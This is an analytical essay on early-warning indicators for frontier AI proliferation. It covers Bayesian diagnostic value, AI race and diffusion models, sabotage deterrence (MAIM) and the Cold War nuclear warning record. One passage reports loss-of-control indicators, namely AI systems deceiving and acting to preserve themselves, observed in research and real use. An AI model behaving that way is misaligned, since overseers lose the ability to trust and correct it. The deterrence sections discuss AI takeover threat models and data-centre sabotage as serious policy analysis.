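# Early-Warning Indicators for Dangerous Shifts in Frontier AI Proliferation

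## What a dangerous shift is and what counts as a warning sign

Early-warning indicators for frontier AI proliferation are developments that analysts name in advance because they would suggest that the most capable AI systems are becoming more dangerously distributed among companies, states and other holders. The method comes from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts listed the steps a hostile state would probably take before attacking, and watched for them. The equivalent for AI is a list of signs, visible to an outside observer with no access to a company's servers or a ministry's files, that more dangerous actors are gaining capability or that the balance of capability among holders is becoming more dangerous.

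Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, released or not. Proliferation means the spread of a given level of AI capability to more developers, states or other users. If a country acquires last year's frontier capability, that counts as proliferation even if the country is falling further behind this year's frontier.

Building a frontier system takes compute, the processing power that developers get mainly from specialised chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Weights are stored as files, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

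Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let customers use the models only through an interface the developer controls. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall weights it has already published, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. (Its co-authors include staff of Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes leading open-weight models.) Capability can also spread from a closed model through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a top model. Distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward, because it needs an existing model to imitate, but it helps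 followers catch up.

### The six features of a configuration

Most AI safety tests examine one model at a time. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) compares this with banking regulation before the 2008 financial crisis and argues that reviewing individual models is different from managing risks that build up together across the sector. Proliferation is a sector-wide risk, so testing a single model won't show that three more states have acquired a similar one.

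Early warning therefore means watching who holds frontier capability at a given time, how far apart the holders are, and how well that capability is secured and observed. Six features describe this configuration.

- How many actors are at the frontier. Chatham House, the London policy institute, places the United States and China firmly in the lead but thinks the field may become multipolar. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, likewise see just a few countries producing frontier models, with many groups not far behind.
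- The gap between them. The usual measure is capability lag, the time between one group's model reaching a level of performance and another group's model matching it. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models behind closed ones at four months on its general index. The lag between the leader and its nearest rival is a separate number, and it can widen while the open-weight lag shrinks.
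- Who controls them. A private company, a company under government direction and a military laboratory may hold equally capable models and do very different things with them. Control can change hands overnight with no change in capability at all.
- How well the holders secure their weights. A thief who copies weights becomes a second holder without a training run, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice.
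- How much outsiders can see. The public and policymakers know least about systems that companies use only internally. Pruet and colleagues add that a state's advances inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see.
- How far the capability has spread to users at large. Once a developer publishes weights, it can no longer trace what people do with them. Downloads overstate the spread, though: as Tse and colleagues observe, running and modifying the largest open-weight models still takes substantial compute and expertise.

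A dangerous shift is a change in one or more of these features that makes large-scale harm more likely. Theories disagree about which configuration is worse. Pruet and colleagues describe two extremes. If militarily important AI needs far more resources than anyone has yet spent, only the United States and perhaps China will have it, and other countries risk military irrelevance. If it needs very few, small groups may be able to build destabilising weapons. Having more holders can also bring both benefits and risks. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure* (2026) predicts that a more multipolar, security-driven AI market will bring new sources of innovation and funding, but also greater instability.

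A shrinking lag between leaders and followers is bad news for someone who fears that terrorists will acquire a capability, but good news for someone who fears that one company or state will get far ahead of the rest. Analysts can therefore interpret a sign only after specifying which configuration it is meant to indicate.

### Indicators and indications

The vocabulary for warning signs comes largely from Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who specialised in warning of attack. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) defines an indicator as a step that an adversary is expected to take, or might take, in preparing for war. An indication is information that such a step is happening. It can be almost anything, including a rumour, a photograph or the absence of something normal.

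For proliferation, an indicator is an observable development named in advance as a sign of movement toward a particular configuration. An example would be "A developer outside the present leading group matches the best closed model within three months." A test result showing such a match would be an indication.

It is hard to agree in advance on what counts as a warning sign. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, a participant in a military planning session recalls that someone proposed defining "unambiguous warning" for future readers of the plan. The officers argued for more than 90 minutes, and whenever one offered a definition, others objected. People who haven't agreed on a definition beforehand are unlikely to agree on one during a crisis.

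AI researchers have already borrowed the method for a different danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven indicators that AI systems are escaping human control, including deception and self-preserving behaviour. All seven have already been observed somewhere, so their presence alone cannot distinguish a bad month from an ordinary one. The institute therefore adds a scale on which level 1 means the behaviour appears only in research settings, level 3 means several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, and level 5 means control has fundamentally failed. Indicators of proliferation need something similar. An observer can check a stated lag on a stated test by a stated kind of developer, whereas "open-weight models are improving" is always true and therefore useless as a warning sign.

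### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator appears before the shift it concerns, and a lagging indicator appears afterwards. For example, a large order for chips comes before the model the buyer will train on them, while a test score can come only after the model exists.

Leading indicators are more useful but harder to obtain. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the leading indicator most relevant to sudden jumps in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They also say that the frontier laboratories are best placed to track it, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signals would do far worse.

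Anyone can measure an open-weight model, but only after its weights are published and can't be taken back. The measurements still help estimate roughly when the next model will arrive, if the lag has held for the last few.

Analysts should not rely too heavily on the distinction. American intelligence agencies once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but Grabo reports that most lists later dropped the practice because it misled people. The time between preparation and action varies. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited more than three months, while the Soviet army made all its preparations to suppress the Hungarian revolt of 1956 in a few days. News of a step can also arrive weeks late, so analysts may learn of a step that preceded the shift only after the shift has happened.

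### Misses, false alarms and diagnostic value

An indicator can fail by missing a real shift or by raising a false alarm when the feared shift is not under way. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, applies to intelligence work the methods that medicine uses to assess diagnoses. A medical test that flags every patient never misses a disease but is worthless. A warning can also identify the right danger but come too late to use. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, challenges the simple division of warnings into successes and failures, but calculating rates of misses and false alarms still requires it.

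What matters is diagnostic value: how much likelier an indication is if the feared shift is under way than if it is not. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's research on probability, gives the rule in its simplest form. In Zlotnick, *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, it reads

R = P × L

where P is the odds of the hypothesis before the new evidence, L is the diagnostic value (the likelihood ratio) and R is the odds afterwards. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, then L is 2, and the report of their movement doubles the odds of war.

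Suppose that an observer starts with a 5% chance that a dangerous shift in AI is under way. An indicator shows in 80% of true shifts and in 20% of other cases. The numbers are invented, but they would describe a rather good indicator. In 1,000 such situations the results come out like this:

| | Shift under way | No shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator seen | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Indicator not seen | 10 | 760 | 770 |
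| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 situations in which the indicator appears, 40 (about 17%) are real shifts. Zlotnick's rule gives the same answer, since multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 4 gives 4 to 19. A good indicator has more than tripled the probability of a real shift, but about five out of six alarms are still false.

Suppose a second indicator of equal strength appears and is independent of the first, meaning that whether it appears depends only on whether there is a shift. The odds rise to 16 to 19, a probability of about 46%. Suppose instead that the first indicator was a leaked memo and the second is a newspaper story based on it. Once the memo is out, the story is about as likely to appear without a shift as with one, so its L is close to 1 and the probability stays near 17%. An observer who multiplied the odds by 4 again would get a probability more than two and a half times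 the correct one.

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals rather than looking for one definitive measure. This helps only to the extent that the signals are independent, and in AI they often overlap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is 6 to 7 months. These estimates are only partly independent, because both rely on models from one developer, Z.ai, and anything peculiar to those models would skew both in the same direction.

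In the example, situations without a shift outnumber those with one 19 to 1, so false alarms make a warning less reliable than misses do. If the indicator caught every true shift instead of 80%, the probability that a warning is correct would rise only from 17% to 21%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise it to 46%, as much as adding a second indicator would.

The absence of an indicator is also evidence, though weaker than people tend to assume. In the example, it lowers the probability from 5% to 1.3%, but that depends on the generous assumption that the indicator shows in 80% of true shifts. Grabo warns that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and that intelligence collectors will observe a smaller fraction still. If an indicator shows in 40% of true shifts and 10% of other cases, the ratio is still 4, so a sighting is worth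 as much as before, but its absence lowers the probability only to 3.4%.

The diagnostic value of evidence also changes with circumstances. Zlotnick notes that when a large country has threatened a small one for weeks, the only believable alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of invasion, and troops would move to the border in either case. A report of troop movements therefore has an L of about 1 at the time, even if it looks decisive in hindsight. Similarly, once everyone accepts that a government is investing heavily in AI for economic reasons, one more huge data centre might be little help in judging whether it also has a secret military project. Evidence also ages, so last year's lag, like last year's diplomatic assurance, may no longer hold.

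A low probability can still justify a response. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), the head of the US cyber agency CISA from 2021 to 2025 calls for a weekly council of officials and AI companies to ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the latest signals is, and what to do if it were true. This is a sensible way to decide where to look next, but using it to estimate probability would ignore the 190 false alarms, which is presumably why the proposal also includes gathering the evidence on both sides. A 17% probability justifies closer inspection, which takes few resources, but not taking over a company, which takes many.

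The 80% and the 20% are hard to estimate because sudden changes are rare. As Zlotnick saw, it takes many trials to collect a few informative ones. AI has almost no record of such trials, so analysts have looked to the longer nuclear record.

### Two assumptions behind the method

Borrowing from nuclear warning means borrowing two assumptions, and it is an open question whether either holds for AI.

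The first assumption is that the actors are known and lasting. The compilers of indicator lists drew on general logic, a particular state's military doctrine, and that state's behavior in its last crisis. The last two sources are useful only if the adversary stays the same long enough to have habits. The early American lists treated the Soviet Union and China as one bloc, and the agencies had to write separate lists when the two split. That was a single change, and both governments continued to exist, whereas an AI developer can reach the frontier within a few years, merge with another, or come under the control of a state.

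The second assumption is that analysts can count what the actors hold. In the 1950s the United States considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force, but that force had a definite size, and a missile that one state gave to another was no longer in the first state's arsenal. Model weights can be copied without loss, and Tse and colleagues find their real-world spread difficult to track after an open release. Chips are physical objects and so easier to count. Pruet and colleagues accordingly propose measuring the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality, and how quickly it could turn its computing power to national purposes in an emergency. Both figures depend on which models the country has available, which can change when a single file is copied.

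## Formal models of which configurations are dangerous

Analysts need a theory to interpret an indicator. Several researchers have built models to work out when a shrinking lead is a warning sign and when it is reassuring. The models are simple and their numbers are mostly illustrative, but to build one, researchers have to specify what causes the danger, so analysts know what to look for.

### Racing and safety

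*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

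A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, reflects how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the most capable team, if that team is fully cautious, by dropping every precaution. If μ is 10, dropping precautions makes little difference.

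Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader sets its safety at 0.5, the follower can win by setting its own just below 0.2. The follower will take that gamble, because winning gives it almost a 20% chance of a working AI and losing is worth nothing to it. The leader foresees this and lowers its safety to 0.3. The follower then has nothing to gain, because it could draw level only by dropping all its precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader therefore wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

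The general rule is

s = Δ / e

where s is the leader's safety (at most 1) and Δ is its lead. If the lead doubles to 0.6, the risk falls from 70% to 40%. It also falls to 40% if enmity halves, because the follower now gets something from the leader's success and has less reason to gamble. In this model a narrowing lead is bad news, and the more the rivals dislike each other, the worse it is.

Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the capabilities the teams might have, under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

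| Situation | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and adding teams usually increases it. The exception is when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

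Surprisingly, complete ignorance is the safest state in every row. When teams know about themselves, openness between teams is safer in the second row and secrecy is safer in the third. Under secrecy, a reckless winner appears only if every team happens to be weak, whereas under openness two strong teams that happen to be close together are enough. As μ grows, the second situation becomes more likely than the first.

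The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts. Its race has one prize and one possible moment of disaster, and the teams cannot negotiate, steal or attack. There is also no obvious way to measure μ or e for a real AI company. Only the direction of each effect carries over to real races, and even that depends on an assumption that later work dropped.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the highest score wins with certainty. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states race, and a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

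1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and over 99% of the time if m is 50.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners improves the chance of winning more when small leads settle the outcome. Decisiveness also determines whether openness is dangerous. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, openness is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, the point at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races openness is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind stops cutting corners. The warning that too much information is dangerous therefore applies mainly to the last stretch of a race, or to a technology whose next steps are already clear.

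Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance by running risky tests during the race. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both take less care. This version seems closer to AI than the original, since several companies release powerful models every year and the second-best can also do harm.

No one can observe m directly, but the authors suggest using the confidence states express about progress as a proxy. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of success, and in 1944 the United States spent 0.4% of its GDP on the project. On this view, official claims that a breakthrough is imminent and certain are a warning sign even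 if they are wrong, because states act on what they believe about m.

The paper offers four historical races as support, one for each combination of small or large gap and public or secret capability. In the missile race of the 1950s, for example, American officials believed that a secretive Soviet Union was far ahead, so they built missiles quickly. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. The cases fit the model well, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are a weak test.

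Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different conclusion about the lead in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower holds back unless it catches up, so catching up is dangerous. If they are very hostile, a larger gap means more risk, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, and a follower that closes the gap makes everyone safer. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

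Knowing that the gap between two states has shrunk from eight months to four is therefore not enough to tell whether things are getting better or worse. An analyst also needs some estimate of how hostile the two states are.

### How capability spreads

Race models are about who gets there first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, are more concerned with everyone who gets there later. In their model, the performance p of an AI system depends on the money i that a developer invests in training compute:

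p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

These improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also increase the performance that a given budget buys, so the biggest spenders move ahead too (the performance effect). Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency improves tenfold a year and that three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on a training run. If the biggest spender reaches a dangerous capability this year, the second will reach it next year and the smallest in three years. By then all three will have the capability, but the biggest spender's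 $1 billion will buy what would cost $1 trillion today, so it will be as far ahead of the others as it is now.

Spread alone is therefore weak evidence of a dangerous shift. The model predicts that small laboratories will match the frontier of two years ago in every future, safe or not, so seeing one do so has a diagnostic value close to 1. A change in the speed of spread is more informative. The lag shortens if efficiency improves faster than before, if leaders hit a ceiling above which extra performance is useless, or if someone publishes or steals the weights. It lengthens if leaders raise their spending faster than others or keep their best algorithms secret. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that both were happening.

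Their model treats compute as the main determinant of capability, which works better for general systems than for specialised ones. They note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a thousandth as much compute as the language model GPT-3, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. An observer who tracked only the developers using the most compute would miss this danger.

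If a dangerous capability is going to spread anyway, the important question is how long that will take. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, people know roughly what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and can prepare by fixing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment.

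Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Chip controls can limit who trains the largest models, because that takes enormous data centres, but they can't hold back a fixed capability for long, because it may need a world-class computing cluster at first and only a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large garden was a suspect.

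One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay wide availability, for example by keeping new models closed for a while. The other is to see the capability coming sooner. Early warning is therefore part of the defence, since a buffer that nobody notices is of no use. Toner judged that the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun, because a company had said its models were close to being able to do so.

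*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that control over development gets harder as developers multiply, so societies should work on reducing the harm from a given level of spread. An analyst therefore has to measure both the buffer and the time defence takes, because the buffer is too short whenever defence takes longer than spread. A lag of a few months, which is roughly what recent measurements show, might be enough to update a web browser but not to replace the control software of a water plant. Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail, either because AI advances too fast or because a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much more dangerous. In the second case there would be no buffer.

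### Deterrence by sabotage

In the models so far, followers either speed up or wait, but they could also attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They reason that a rival could threaten a state's survival either by losing control of its superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, or by keeping control and gaining what they call a strategic monopoly, a military advantage large enough to cancel nuclear deterrence.

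The route they fear most is a loop in which AI does AI research without human help. If 10,000 copies of a first-class AI researcher worked around the clock at 100 times human speed, and this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of progress would still take just a year. A lead of a few months at the start of such a loop might become insurmountable by the end.

Sabotage looks feasible because large data centres are hard to hide and even harder to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as usual. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation from espionage to covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They argue that no state will bid for dominance if every state knows its rivals will escalate this way. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after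 nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into three steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China therefore sabotages the American project, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. If each step had a 70% chance of holding given the previous ones, the whole argument would have a 34% chance of holding.

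The most important objection for early warning is that rivals may not see the threshold approaching. Jason Ross Arnold makes this case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). States would mostly watch chips and data centres, but the decisive advance might be a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its model R1 with much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals used, and senior American officials said they were surprised when it was released in January 2025. Progress might also come too fast to interpret, or be spread across too many laboratories. Espionage meant to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from attempts to steal its advances.

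Missing a real danger or acting on a false alarm would be very harmful. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, the United States mistakes this for a dash to superintelligence, and sabotage begins. If false alarms were as common as in the previous section's invented example, most attacks based on a single indicator would hit harmless projects.

Other critics share this concern. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will be able to identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observes that a nuclear attack is a clear red line for nuclear deterrence. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk, also questions whether sabotage could stop a project.

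Pruet and colleagues consider two nations, one of them permanently behind in AI. The lagging nation's incentive to attack depends on how suddenly AI improves. If the benefits arrive gradually, it loses more by attacking than by waiting, but it has a much stronger reason to strike first if they arrive abruptly. A nation is also less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond, so reliable warning could itself reduce the risk of war.

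Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence more dangerous, whether or not states adopt deterrence as a policy. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it does not solve the problem of observation.

They reply that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to act. They propose one red line, a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation on its own. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

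The proposed red line is hard to monitor because any crossing would happen inside a company's own computers, where outsiders see little. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax, so capable states can look inside. That may be true for now, but a state that took their theory seriously would have good reason to tighten security, and other states would then lose their access just as it became most useful.

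Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to open their data centres to inspection, which is in tension with the race models. Emery-Xu and colleagues find openness more dangerous than secrecy when a race is highly decisive and the rivals are hostile and evenly matched. A race to superintelligence between two such states would be highly decisive. The finding doesn't strictly contradict the case for inspection, because states in the race model cannot sabotage each other or make agreements. Still, it would be unwise to count greater transparency between two close rivals as good news without checking whether it comes with any means of enforcement.

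### Concentration or spread

These models arise from a dispute about whether it is worse for very few actors or very many to hold powerful AI.

People who fear the spread of AI point to the advantages attackers have. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that power grids and water systems may run for years without a security update, because they can't stop operating or because the supplier has gone out of business. In biology, a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A similar group with expert guidance from an AI system might do far worse. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend sharing technologies that favour defence and restricting those that favour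 attack and could cause a catastrophe.

Having a better AI might not be enough to prevent harm from weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders in AI to use their stronger models to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. But they doubt this will work in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for something designed with a weaker one.

People who fear concentration worry about what the few would do with their power. Hendrycks and colleagues, who fear both concentration and wide proliferation, think a state with sole possession of superintelligence could combine military dominance with automated surveillance and become a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. A milder worry is that a company with an early lead can build its models into products that customers find hard to leave, and so keep its market after losing its technical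 lead.

Efforts to stop the spread can also concentrate power, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Because followers are only months behind, they say, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even customers' access to closed ones to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. It would need a permanent say over what companies and researchers may publish, and would probably want further powers with each new technology. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo the protection, leaving a society that had relied on it unprepared.

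They also argue that openness helps defenders. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals. The restrictions were eventually lifted, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

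The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that hospitals, schools and power grids are badly defended and that limits on access might help in the short run. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can keep up with attackers. Much of the disagreement is about slow-moving systems and about biology, where Kapoor and Narayanan hope to stop attacks at later steps, such as obtaining materials and equipment. Analysts can observe some of this directly, for instance how long utilities take to install a security update and how many DNA suppliers screen their orders. If those numbers improve faster than the lag shrinks, wider access is less alarming.

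### What each theory says to watch

Which theory fits best depends partly on technical facts that nobody knows yet. Pruet and colleagues list twelve such uncertainties in three groups.

- **Deterrence and force:** when AI will speed up militarily important science, how far it will lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and what would let it surpass humans at strategy.
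- **National resources:** whether compute will decide national power, how far the compute for running models will shape growth and military advantage, how much compute and research the key capabilities require, and how costs will change.
- **Understanding rivals:** whether AI can infer secrets from unprotected information, how well it will turn data into options under uncertainty, how much it will speed up decisions, how well it can predict and influence behaviour, and whether it can make important discoveries in a data centre while outsiders see almost nothing.

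Hidden discoveries are the most troubling possibility for early warning. Pruet and colleagues expect that changes in how well states understand their rivals could erode traditional warning indicators and produce new ones.

Until the uncertainties shrink, it makes sense to track the variables from several theories. Analysts should also note whether each measurement refers to the lead over the nearest rival or the lead over open-weight models, since most of the theories concern only one of them.

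| Theory | Variables to watch | What a narrowing lead means |
|---|---|---|
| Race for safety or speed (Armstrong and colleagues) | Number of serious contenders, gap between the top two, hostility, how much time corner-cutting saves | Bad |
| Race with luck (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | How certain states are of a breakthrough, what they know of each other, risky tests by those behind | Bad if the race is decisive and both sides can see the gap |
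| Early deployment (Stafford and colleagues) | Gap and hostility together | Bad between moderate rivals, good between bitter ones |
| Diffusion (Pilz and colleagues) | Cost of reaching a fixed capability, leaders' spending, performance ceilings, published or stolen weights | Depends on the cause |
| Adaptation buffer (Toner) | Date when a capability is first foreseeable, date when it is widely available, progress of defences | Bad if the follower is an open-weight model |
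| Sabotage deterrence (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Automation of AI research, fortification of data centres, sabotage, smuggled chips | Good between great powers, bad if terrorists are catching up |
| Resilience (Kapoor and Narayanan) | Speed of security updates, screening of dangerous materials, growth of government control over releases | Matters less than the state of defences |

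## What the nuclear record shows about warning signs

Analysts can use theories of racing, spread and sabotage to decide what to watch, but they need a record of past warnings and outcomes to judge whether the signs are reliable. The longest such record concerns nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, both superpowers looked for signs that the other was about to attack. Governments also tried to forecast which countries would build the bomb next.

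The search for signs of a nuclear attack shows how false alarms arise, but not how often the signs would have missed a real attack, because none came. Only about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so forecasters have had few successful programs to predict.

### Capability and intent

*The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that remained top secret until 2015, gives an example of what American warning staffs collected. In June 1984 the CIA director, William Casey, sent President Reagan indicators that the agency's warning staff had compiled. The Soviet Union had stopped lending soldiers for the harvest, converted tractor plants to make tanks, delayed troop rotations, called up more reservists, restricted Westerners' travel and prepared its citizens for war through civil defence programmes.

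A government might do any of these things without having decided to attack. Warning analysts therefore separate capability (what an adversary could do) from intent (what it means to do). Military planners have traditionally preferred to judge capability, which is easier to see. Grabo thought warning analysts had to judge intent as well. A state may remain capable of attacking its neighbour for decades, and a warning that lasts that long is useless. The best evidence of intent is often preparation well beyond what the state's ordinary purposes require.

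Casey suggested looking at what a government's actions put at risk. Threatening speeches risk little, but the Soviet measures left military resources vulnerable and could have caused discontent among consumers and troops. A government that was only posturing would be less likely to take those risks, so measures that carry them are more informative than speeches.

A costly measure shows that a government is serious, but not whether its aims are offensive or defensive. States call up reservists both when they expect to be attacked and when they plan to attack. Moving AI data centres underground would be similarly ambiguous, since a government might do it to prepare a bid for dominance or to protect itself against sabotage.

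### What Soviet agents counted

The Soviet Union's warning effort was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet security and intelligence service (the KGB), told its senior officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made the search for evidence their highest priority.

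The KGB already had a computer model for comparing the superpowers. The Board reports that it went into use in 1979 and contained 40,000 weighted data items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date. The United States had a fixed score of 100. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70, but by 1984 its score was 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would have to tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

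These numbers measured relative strength, a kind of capability. The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. The data could not test that assumption, because the score would have been 45 whether or not anyone in Washington was planning a war. An index of national AI power would have the same weakness if its users treated a large lead as evidence that the leading country intended to use it.

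Agents abroad looked for more direct signs. The KGB summarised them in *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), a catalogue that survives in East German files. Some entries are sensible. If the President moved to a command bunker, or if crews loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft that were not normally on alert, the Soviet Union would certainly have wanted to know. Many others have obvious everyday explanations, such as those suggested in the right-hand column here:

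| Sign in the KGB's catalogue | What it might reveal | Everyday explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many official cars parked at the White House | Crisis meetings | A budget dispute |
| A mass campaign for blood donations | Preparation for casualties | A shortage of blood |
| Mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of meat | Wartime food reserves | Expensive animal feed |
| Closure of the largest museums | Removal of art to safety | Repairs |
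| Transfers of bank assets to Switzerland | Protection of wealth | Taxes or exchange rates |
| Closer surveillance of Soviet officials | Concealment of war plans | More Soviet spying |

The KGB warned its agents that repair work might be a pretext for closing a museum, and that an exercise might be a pretext for keeping troops at high readiness. Governments do use pretexts, so the warnings had some basis. But an agent who follows them has to report every museum repair and every exercise, which raises the false-alarm rate.

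RYAN led to more Soviet spying on American military plans, which the FBI noticed from 1982 onwards. If the FBI responded by watching Soviet officials more closely, that extra surveillance would itself have been one of the warning signs those officials were looking for.

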